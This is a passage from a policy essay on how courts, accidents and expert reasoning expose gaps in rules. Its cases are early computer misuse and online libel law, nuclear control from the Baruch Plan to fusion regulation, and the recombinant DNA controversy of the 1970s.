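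Prodigy, a rival service, advertised itself as suitable for families. It used software to screen posts for offensive language and paid or contracted "board leaders" who could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of criminal fraud. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, but Justice Stuart Ain of a New York trial court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that the company was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had made a "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control.

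Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. A service that removed nothing had a distributor's protection, while one that removed some messages risked liability for the rest. The distinction between publishers and distributors had worked for print because a newspaper editor who controls the content can also read it before publication, but Prodigy controlled some of its content without being able to read most of it.

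Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts and protects it when it removes objectionable material. According to the conference report on the bill, the section was meant to overrule decisions such as the one in Prodigy because they obstructed a federal policy of helping parents control what their children saw online.

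A coverage gap is therefore easier to see in a judgment than a purpose gap. Prosecutors lost in Gold and Schifreen's case because no offence fitted, and anyone reading the judgment can see what was missing. Stratton Oakmont had a cause of action, a defendant and a favourable ruling, so one can see a gap there only by predicting how other services will respond and deciding whether that result is bad. Justice Ain had considered this and was untroubled, because he expected customers who wanted a family service to pay enough to cover the added risk of liability. Congress disagreed with him about policy, and further interpretation of libel law could not have settled that disagreement.

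The two kinds of gap also appeared in different branches of law, probably because a criminal court must acquit if it finds no offence, while a civil court must decide for one side or the other and so usually stretches an old category to cover the new facts. The problems then appear in the consequences of applying that category.

### How much a lost case proves

A prosecutor can lose because the law has a gap or because the charge was badly chosen. When British parliamentarians in the All Party Internet Group reviewed the Computer Misuse Act, Lord Justice Buxton, an English appeal judge, advised them to look for actual cases in which the conduct deserved criminal punishment, there was enough evidence of it, and the Act did not permit a prosecution (*Revision of the Computer Misuse Act*, 2004). These tests can distinguish a gap in the law from a badly chosen charge, and they also work on the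 earlier cases.

| Case | Did the conduct deserve punishment? | Was there enough evidence? | Did existing law prevent a prosecution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and Schifreen | The Court of Appeal took no view; Parliament later said yes | Yes | Yes for access; less clearly for altering data |
| LaMacchia | Probably, in the judge's opinion | Untested, as there was no trial | Yes |
| ILOVEYOU | Yes | Doubtful | Yes under the card law; the theft charge failed on the evidence |

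The complaint that prosecutors chose poor charges is partly justified in Gold and Schifreen. British prosecutors had already used criminal damage law in a computer case in 1985, and the two men had altered data as well as read it, so that charge might have covered the alterations. It would not have covered someone who only read data, and the Court of Appeal said explicitly that access alone was not a crime. In the ILOVEYOU case, *New attempt to jail love bug man* in *The Irish Times* reports that investigators in Manila disputed the dismissal and asked prosecutors to revive the charges, arguing that the prosecutors had overlooked the virus's use in breaking into computers. This case is the most famous of the three, but it is the weakest evidence of a gap in the law.

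Buxton's tests are useful against exaggerated claims. Several witnesses before the parliamentarians, all with a special interest in the subject, wanted new offences of hacking and distributing viruses. The 1990 Act already covered both, and courts had sent several virus writers to prison under it. Other witnesses wanted a definition of "computer", which the drafters had deliberately left out so that courts could keep up with technology. When the parliamentarians asked for a case where the lack of a definition had caused trouble, nobody could give one.

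The tests can also miss real gaps, because prosecutors avoid cases they expect to lose and defendants often plead guilty. In 2001 a British teenager, Raphael Gray, admitted stealing credit card details from shopping websites through insecure features that the owners had left switched on. He might have argued that he was authorised to access a website open to everyone, but because he pleaded guilty, no court ruled on the point. A lack of failed prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that the law is adequate, and even weaker for cyber operations between states, which seldom come before a court.

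### Whether courts would have adapted

Courts sometimes correct their own mistakes before the legislature needs to act. In 1997 English judges held that police officers who used the police computer to look up cars parked outside an ex-wife's house had not broken the Computer Misuse Act, because they were entitled to use the system. The ruling seemed to exempt every dishonest insider. Two years later, in a case about credit card data used to steal a million dollars from American cash machines, the House of Lords ruled that permission to see some data did not extend to all of it. The parliamentarians concluded that no amendment was needed.

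Higher courts might also have rejected the Prodigy ruling. Justice Ain was a trial judge, and his ruling only allowed a trial on whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care, as MediaLawLetter (1995) noted. The parties settled before any appeal. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court reasoned that a service did not have to guarantee the content of millions of messages just because it excluded some vulgar ones. If Congress had waited four years, New York at least would probably have dropped the rule that worried Congress. But services would have spent those years unsure of their liability, and courts in other states could have disagreed.

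Waiting would have helped much less with hacking. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) explains that judges can extend a common-law rule to new facts if the reasons for the rule still apply, but cannot extend a statute beyond its wording. If a statute made drivers of horse-drawn carriages strictly liable for hitting pedestrians, a court could not apply it to drivers of cars. She recommends that legislatures generally wait to see how courts handle common-law rules, but act sooner when the defective rule is a statute. By that standard, Parliament was right to act on Gold and Schifreen, and Congress acted too soon after Prodigy.

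### Statutes that go further than the case

A legislature that reacts to one case can also write too broad a law. Section 230 removed the penalty on moderation, but in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeal court held that it also protected a service that had been told about a defamatory post. Online services therefore no longer had the duty that CompuServe had owed as a distributor. Bennett Moses gives a reason to expect such broad laws. Online services are few, organised and certain to carry a libel eventually, so they lobby. Hardly anyone lobbies because they might be libelled, whereas in court the victim and the service each have a lawyer.

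The CyberUp Campaign makes a similar complaint about the Computer Misuse Act, which it wants reformed. It argues that the Act's ban on unauthorised access leaves security professionals who act in good faith unsure of their legal position. Gold and Schifreen's conduct shows why good-faith research is hard to separate from criminal hacking, since they too were mostly demonstrating what they could do. By contrast, a lawyer told Cutler (2000), in the Voice of America report *Philippines / Cyber Law*, that the Philippine law was already out of date. The country's legislature changed the law's hacking clause in a broader cybercrime act in 2012.

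These faults are better evidence that the new rules were badly drafted than that existing law was adequate. A failed prosecution identifies conduct that the law does not cover. It gives drafters very little help in deciding how to treat similar conduct, such as a researcher testing a bank's website, because the court considered only one defendant's actions.

### Why the evidence comes after the harm

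Courts rule on disputes that have already happened. A prosecution can expose a gap in the law only after someone has acted, the police have found them, and a prosecutor has charged them and lost. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act came more than five years after the first Prestel break-in. The person whose case exposes the gap also normally goes free, because new criminal laws do not usually apply to earlier conduct. Any evidence from lawsuits against AI companies will be subject to the same delay.

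Experts often suspect a gap in the law long before a case exposes it. The Scottish Law Commission had proposed a hacking offence in 1987, according to Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary debates, and its counterpart for England and Wales was already studying the question before the House of Lords ruled. The Philippine bill had sat in Congress for four years when the virus struck, partly because legislators did not understand it, Cutler reports. They passed it within about six weeks of the outbreak. Bennett Moses observes that legislatures usually act only when actual events create public or interest-group pressure. In these countries, the law's failures mainly persuaded people other than the specialists. A legislature that waits for such a failure has to accept the first instance of the harm, which may be a few stolen Prestel passwords or billions of dollars in damage.

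## Nuclear energy: reasoning before harm and lessons from accidents

Experts sometimes propose rules before a failure occurs. In early 1946, a few months after the first atomic bombs, five American consultants proposed international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, to prevent an arms race that had hardly begun. They knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they had to predict how countries would behave once several of them could build it. Governments never adopted their plan. By contrast, forty years later, governments agreed on two nuclear treaties within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl.

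### The case against relying on inspection

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. Two months later a State Department committee asked five consultants how international control might work. They were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. After seven weeks of study, they set out a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and the committee's chairman, Dean Acheson.

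The United Nations Charter already restricted the use of force, but the consultants thought it needed a specific addition for the bomb. (Whether existing law forbade using nuclear weapons at all is a separate dispute, which later contributed to the ban treaty of 2017.) Most people had in mind a ban on atomic weapons, enforced by international inspectors. The consultants first tried to design such a system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not make a ban work.

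Much of the difficulty in controlling nuclear weapons came from the overlap between civilian and military technology. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, which can fuel another power plant or go into a bomb. If a treaty banned only the bomb, most of the work leading up to one would stay legal. An inspector who found a uranium mine would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the ore.

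Inspectors would also have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists and perhaps students were working. They would need to understand the technology as well as the plant engineers did, because they couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people this able would choose a career of auditing and looking for bad faith.

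They gave most weight to rivalry between countries. A government that suspected its neighbour of diverting plutonium would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and every visit by inspectors would amount to an official accusation. National ownership would therefore encourage the cheating that inspectors had to catch.

Barnard and colleagues solved this by changing what counted as a violation. If only an international agency could own uranium mines, anyone else who opened one would break the rule, whatever they planned to do with the ore. An illegal mine would therefore give warning years before a bomb was built.

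They believed that no inspectorate, however well funded, could get the information needed to enforce a simple ban, so they redesigned the rule to be enforceable with less information.

### Dangerous and safe activities

International ownership of everything nuclear would have been hard to justify, so the consultants needed a way to decide which activities it should cover. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, either as it was or after subtle changes. The problems were obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the form of uranium used in bombs), and making the weapon.

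| Activity | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | Produces the other bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps to turn the material into a weapon |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
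| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Diverted fuel would take two or three years to become a few bombs |

An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the dangerous activities. It would license countries to carry out the safe ones and lease them the fuel. Because its own staff would be mining, building reactors and doing research, they would recognise new dangers, and much of the inspection would happen while they gave engineering advice. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have their own.

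The plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would control every later step. The consultants doubted that anyone would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, but controlling uranium would still have covered such bombs because they need a fission explosion to set them off.

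A weaker premise was that nuclear fuel could be denatured, or mixed with something that made it unusable in a bomb and was hard to remove. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) notes that the claim soon raised public questions and that the wartime head of the bomb project called in scientists to examine it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing of the kind the plan required is not technically possible. Without it, many of the "safe" power reactors would have been dangerous, and the international monopoly would have had to grow beyond the roughly half of all nuclear power that the consultants already expected it to cover. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and had given the Authority the job of redrawing it, but a government joining in 1946 could not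 have known how much it was giving up.

### The Baruch Plan

President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier with little knowledge of atomic matters, to present an American plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority, the line between dangerous and safe activities, and a transition in stages. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe found that his plan also left more of the mining and refining to private industry and began with a survey of Soviet resources.

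Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own law. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

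By that time the two sides disagreed less about the need for inspection than their speeches suggested. A scientific adviser had warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

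Many American officials were equally unwilling. They saw the bomb as a defence for Europe and a source of diplomatic leverage, and they expected to stay ahead for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, still compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. Baruch's plan made this worse by requiring the Soviet Union to disclose its research and its uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, observed that American ignorance of these two things was all the Soviet Union had to bargain with.

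Barnard and colleagues had treated the sequence as a matter for negotiators, writing that it might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This seriously limited their argument, because they made a good case for international ownership over a ban enforced by inspectors, while governments compared each step with what they already had. Proving that existing rules are inadequate does not give a government a reason to accept a new rule that leaves it weaker during the transition. Even a better sequence might not have saved the plan, since Zaidi and Dafoe think mistrust and conflicting interests would have defeated it anyway.

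The world later adopted roughly the system the consultants had rejected, in which countries own their nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required this of most countries since 1970. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium while they checked its declared sites, the kind of evasion the consultants had feared. Yet only nine countries are known or believed to have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. The consultants' claim that inspection offered "no prospect of security" therefore looks too strong, although alliances and deterrence may explain much of the restraint.

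### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act while the international talks were still going on, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the country's fissionable material and of the plants that made it in quantity. The consultants had proposed the same arrangement for the whole world.

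The act used public ownership to protect the American lead, whereas the international plan would have used it to give up that lead. The act prohibited sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, including the wartime partners Britain and Canada, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

Congress needed little persuading that new rules were necessary. The main dispute was over how much control the army should have, and even the army's preferred bill would have created new rules. Nobody in this debate had to give anything to a rival country. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the dispute also damaged the international plan by dividing opinion along party lines and taking up the time of the scientists who were campaigning on both issues.

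In 1954 Congress loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear reactors and allowed private companies to own them under licence. Safety then depended largely on national regulators, and for the next forty years no general treaty set binding rules on reactor safety.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers one explanation of why a disaster can bring about change in months when years of argument have not. It describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that usually run separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power is interested. Sometimes a crisis or a change of government brings the streams together and opens a policy window, a short period before attention moves on in which advocates can attach a ready proposal to a problem that officials now want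 to solve.

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied what he called focusing events: sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal a risk of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Because everyone hears the news together, it is harder for an industry or a ministry to keep the problem off the agenda. Birkland found that an event's effect depended heavily on whether organised experts were ready to use it. The United States had such a community of experts for earthquakes but largely lacked one for hurricanes, so earthquakes led to more discussion of policy.

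Both accounts explain when rules change, but they do not show that the old rules were inadequate. An accident can also happen because someone broke an adequate rule. Before treating an accident as evidence of a gap in the rules, one has to identify the duty that was missing.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. By then, people in neighbouring countries had lost more than two days in which they could have kept children indoors or cattle off contaminated grass.

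No general treaty required a country to warn others of a nuclear accident, but a lawyer could have argued that unwritten international law did. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice had held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. It was unclear whether that principle covered drifting radioactivity, how quickly a country had to give a warning and what the warning had to contain. This was an uncertain coverage gap, and waiting for a court to resolve it would have done little to protect people downwind.

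The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, had already drawn up guidelines on notification and emergency assistance after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The guidelines were not binding, and the Soviet Union had not followed them. In the summer of 1986, experts met in Vienna to turn them into two treaties, which the IAEA's member states adopted on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

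The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to report at once any civilian accident whose radiation could significantly affect another country, and to give the time, the place and what it knows about the release. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had himself called for an early-warning system in May. The Convention on Assistance sets out how to request and supply help, though it does not oblige anyone to provide it. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the notification treaty required very little of governments before an accident. They did not have to change a reactor, admit an inspector or give up a weapon. They also did not have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

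Neither treaty dealt with the causes of the explosion. The reactor's power could rise as its cooling water turned to steam, its emergency shutdown system could briefly increase the power further, and the operators had disabled safety systems for a test. Binding international rules on reactor safety took another eight years. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in eastern Europe.

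The Chernobyl accident exposed the lack of warning to other countries and the reactor's unsafe design. Governments dealt quickly with the lack of warning, which was cheap to fix and for which they had a text ready. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires each country to license its civilian nuclear power plants, assess their safety and maintain a regulator. Governments report on their progress at regular meetings, where other governments question them, but the convention has no penalties and few technical standards.

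### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake disconnected Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant from the electricity grid. A tsunami about fourteen metres high then flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The disaster met every part of Birkland's definition, and this time a safety convention was already in force.

Some of what went wrong in Japan looks more like a breach of the convention than a gap in it. The convention required countries to separate their nuclear regulator effectively from any body that promoted nuclear energy, but Japan's regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted it. The convention also required countries to reassess hazards at each site when necessary, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that both the regulator and the plant's owner had known about the tsunami risk and put off dealing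 with it. Japan created a more independent regulator that year. There was also an institutional gap at the international level, because under the convention other governments could have questioned the old arrangement but could not have forced Japan to change it.

Switzerland argued that the convention's design rules were also too weak. In 2013 it proposed an amendment requiring new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would cause long-term contamination of land outside the plant. The same objective would guide safety improvements at existing plants, which made the proposal expensive for countries with many old reactors.

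The United States was among the opponents of the amendment, arguing that ratification would take years and would bind only some countries. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, the parties dropped the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration contains much of the Swiss objective, but it calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing plants and is not legally binding. Governments agreed to discuss their progress at the convention's review meetings.

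The American worry about uneven obligations was reasonable, since a treaty amendment binds only the countries that accept it. But the European Union, whose legislature could bind all its members at once, had written a similar objective into a binding directive in July 2014. The parties to the convention had no such legislature. The failure in Vienna is therefore weak evidence that the existing convention was good enough. It is better evidence that the convention was hard to amend and that its members disliked the likely cost.

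### Fusion and the choice of an existing framework

American regulators are now deciding which rules should apply to fusion, before any commercial fusion plant has operated. Existing reactors split uranium atoms, while fusion machines would generate electricity by joining hydrogen atoms into helium. Barnard and colleagues doubted that anyone would soon reproduce this process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had detailed rules for reactors and a lighter set for radioactive by-products, including those used in industrial radiography.

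In 2023 the NRC's commissioners considered three ways to regulate fusion machines, according to Nuclear News' *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes* (2026). They could treat the machines much like fission reactors, place them under the by-product rules, or combine the two approaches so that riskier designs faced stricter requirements. The agency's staff recommended the combination, but the commissioners chose the by-product rules.

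Their technical grounds were fairly strong. A fusion machine needs no uranium or plutonium, so it has no chain reaction that could run out of control. Fusion also stops within moments if the hot gas cools. The main hazards are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can escape, and machine parts that become radioactive in use. The NRC (2026) explained in a report to Congress that its by-product rules could safely handle the hazards of near-term designs. Reactor rules would have had a purpose gap, because they would have made companies guard against meltdowns that could not happen.

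The weapons question is less simple because neutrons from a fusion machine could turn uranium into plutonium if someone placed uranium around the machine. This is the sort of subtle alteration that worried the consultants in 1946. An operator who did this would need further licences, but inspectors would have to be able to notice the change.

The NRC still needed new rules after choosing an existing framework. Its *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposal published on 26 February 2026, would amend ten parts of the agency's regulations, including by adding new definitions of "fusion machine" and "by-product material". Public comments closed in late May, and as of December 2026 the rule remains a proposal. The NRC has until December 2027 to issue the final version.

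Licensing has started anyway, because many American states regulate by-product material under agreements with the NRC. In June, Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion regulations, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). By early September, it had issued a commercial licence to Type One Energy for the Bull Run site (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026).

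The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power, calls the by-product route "the most sensible near-term solution" in *The Fusion Framework*, its comment on the proposal. The words "near-term" matter because nobody has yet run a commercial fusion machine. The NRC expects the first to start as early as 2028. It plans to write new guidance from that experience within about a year and then begin a separate rule for certifying mass-produced designs. In 2023 the commissioners also told their staff to come back to them if a design posed hazards well beyond those of the near-term machines.

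## Recombinant DNA: evidence that moved experts in both directions

In 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, although the experiments had not hurt anyone. Three years later several of them opposed bills in Congress that would have made safety rules for this research binding on every laboratory. By then they had learned more about the hazard and had seen what a law might do to their work. When experts change their minds about new rules, new evidence and professional interest often both favor the change. The records of this dispute are good enough for a reader to separate the two, at least in part.

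### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. An enzyme cuts the DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that readily stick together. Scientists can then splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies as it multiplies. By 1974 they had copied toad and fruit-fly DNA this way in *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a standard laboratory bacterium with other strains that live in the human gut.

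The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971 with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a graduate student mentioned the plan at a summer course and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack did not want anyone putting genes from a possible cancer virus into a bacterium that grows in people. SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and many recipients had antibodies to it. Berg put off the bacterial part of the work.

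In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *E. coli* can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory strain to others. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

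Scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide when to resume paused recombinant DNA experiments. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants, including 21 journalists. Most of the rest did this research or planned to. They voted by show of hands, and an overwhelming majority agreed that most experiments could go ahead with containment matched to the risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

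### The search for an existing law

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of engineered organisms. But as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, they were binding only on research that NIH supported. A university that ignored them could lose its grants, but NIH had no such penalty for a company without federal money.

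Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, at first thought the agency's advisory committee was enough to oversee the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He then chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for a way to regulate researchers the NIH did not cover. Its lawyers examined four statutes in detail.

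| Existing statute | What it covered | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Employees' safety at work | Generally left out state employees, including many university researchers |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Chemical substances | An exemption for research made it doubtful that officials could require registration |
| Hazardous Materials Transportation Act | Shipments of dangerous material | Did not reach work inside a laboratory |
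| Public Health Service Act, section 361 | The spread of communicable disease | Nobody had shown that the new organisms caused disease |

In *Summary Statement*, Fredrickson (1977) told a Senate subcommittee that no statute or combination of statutes would "clearly reach all research". His committee therefore recommended a new law requiring laboratories to get a licence and register their projects. The law would cover production as well as research, because officials could not easily tell where a laboratory experiment ended and a pilot plant began.

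Two environmental groups had read section 361 more broadly. In November 1976 they petitioned the health secretary to regulate all recombinant DNA work under it, arguing that an engineered microbe might cause a communicable disease. Whether the section applied therefore depended on the disputed question of whether the organisms could make people ill. Several signatories of the 1974 letter later used the same act to argue that Congress did not need to pass a special law, because officials already had enough authority.

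### Why scientists opposed the bills

Members of the 1977–78 Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that NIH invited leading scientists on 23 February 1977 to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Until then, he writes, many had been indifferent. A bitter public forum two weeks later ended any remaining indifference, and scientific societies began to lobby Congress.

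Researchers objected that a statute would be slow to change in a field where knowledge changed monthly. They also trusted NIH's panels of fellow scientists, and Senator Edward Kennedy had rewritten the administration's bill to give control to a new commission independent of NIH. But a federal law that overrode local rules appealed to scientists who feared a patchwork of bans, because it might have protected them from city councils. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had held hearings on whether to allow the research at all.

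By October 1977 Berg himself considered the main House bill unwarranted and unwise. He accepted the view of infection specialists that adding a little foreign DNA to K-12, the weakened *E. coli* strain in use, could not make it dangerous to the public. He and other signatories of the 1974 letter now thought their early fears had been exaggerated. They pointed to more than 250 studies that had used the technique with no sign of harm. These studies were limited evidence of safety, because the scientists had mostly worked under containment and few had looked for slow or subtle effects.

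Congress passed none of the bills. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, which discusses a later bill, Zimmerman blamed some of the resistance on scientists who mistook federal involvement for repression. He had signed the environmental groups' petition before working for a House committee, so he was not neutral either. The later bill, which would have extended the NIH safety requirements to private laboratories for only two years, also failed.

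### Three tests of the hazard

About fifty specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review what was known about E. coli K-12. A Stanford laboratory had isolated the strain from a patient in 1922, and after decades in laboratories it was poorly adapted to the gut. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria. A bacterium needs several abilities at once to start an epidemic, such as attaching to the gut, resisting the body's defences and spreading to new hosts. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

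Some participants objected to how others used this conclusion. Even if K-12 could not cause an epidemic, it might pass a plasmid to a hardier bacterium before dying, and the participants had not reached the same agreement about that risk. Gorbach's summary circulated in Washington months before the proceedings appeared in May 1978. Later studies gave the critics some support by showing that deliberately disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than their designers had predicted. Researchers had also done too little testing of whether the strains passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that make up most of the gut's population.

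A second argument was that the kind of recombination scientists were doing already happened in nature. Annie Chang and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, reported in 1977 that living *E. coli* could cut and join DNA with the same enzyme that scientists used in test tubes. When given both mouse and bacterial DNA, the cells could join the two. Cohen concluded that at least some recombinant molecules were examples of a natural process. He told NIH about the result before publication, and it soon reached the Senate. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, citing new scientific information.

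The experiment showed that such joining was possible inside a cell, but critics pointed out that Chang and Cohen had supplied the DNA and treated the bacteria to make them absorb it. Their result could not show how often this happens in a gut or a river. A natural process can also be dangerous, as the spread of antibiotic resistance between bacteria shows. The experiment was therefore good evidence against the claim that scientists were crossing a barrier never crossed in nature, but weak evidence that any particular combination was safe.

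Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH designed a more direct test of whether bacteria could carry a viral infection into an animal. They put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12. They chose polyoma because it infects at very low doses and leaves antibodies that are easy to detect. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory, but opponents still sued to stop the study. A judge refused to block it in March 1978.

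None of the mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them caught polyoma. The researchers also tested a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Injecting this virus infected some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Rowe and Martin's group stressed that the hazard was much weaker than that of the natural virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* in December 1979 that the positive results deserved more attention, since bacteria and their viruses might give polyoma a new way into an animal. Both readings fit the data. The study made the simplest version of the danger feared in 1974 much less likely, but it covered only one animal virus and could not rule out danger from others.

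### How far the data explain the change

The dates suggest that new data alone did not turn scientists against legislation. They began lobbying in the weeks after the February meeting, four months before Falmouth and well before Chang and Cohen's result reached the Senate. The polyoma papers came out in March 1979, after the bills had failed and NIH had relaxed its guidelines. Some scientists also had money at stake. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

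Self-interest does not explain everything, though. The same people had asked for a moratorium that delayed their own work, and much of the reassuring knowledge about K-12 was older than the bills. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had lacked advice from infection experts, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The early fears had also assumed that laboratories might use many strains of *E. coli*, including ones that thrive in people. Scientists settled on K-12 and on plasmids that did not easily spread, partly because of Asilomar and the guidelines. The later safety record was therefore partly a result of the rules that scientists now wanted to loosen.

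The data also did not settle whether a statute was needed. Results on K-12 were a good reason to require less containment for experiments with K-12, but they did not show that a company should be free to ignore rules that a university had to follow. Someone could accept everything said at Falmouth and still want a short law that applied the same relaxed rules to everybody, which is roughly what the two-year bill offered. A scientist who thought the hazard negligible could answer that even a short law did not justify the paperwork, but the scientists had a personal interest in avoiding that burden as well as expertise in judging it.

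Their fear of rigid legislation was reasonable, though guidelines turned out to be rigid too. The NIH guidelines needed revision within six months of publication, but they included no procedure for it and barely changed for two and a half years. The January 1979 version exempted many experiments, greatly eased containment requirements for K-12 and allowed for continuous revision. The health secretary also asked the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use their existing powers over private laboratories. Fredrickson had told the Senate in 1977 that the country needed a new law, but he now hoped that nobody would revive the attempt to pass one.

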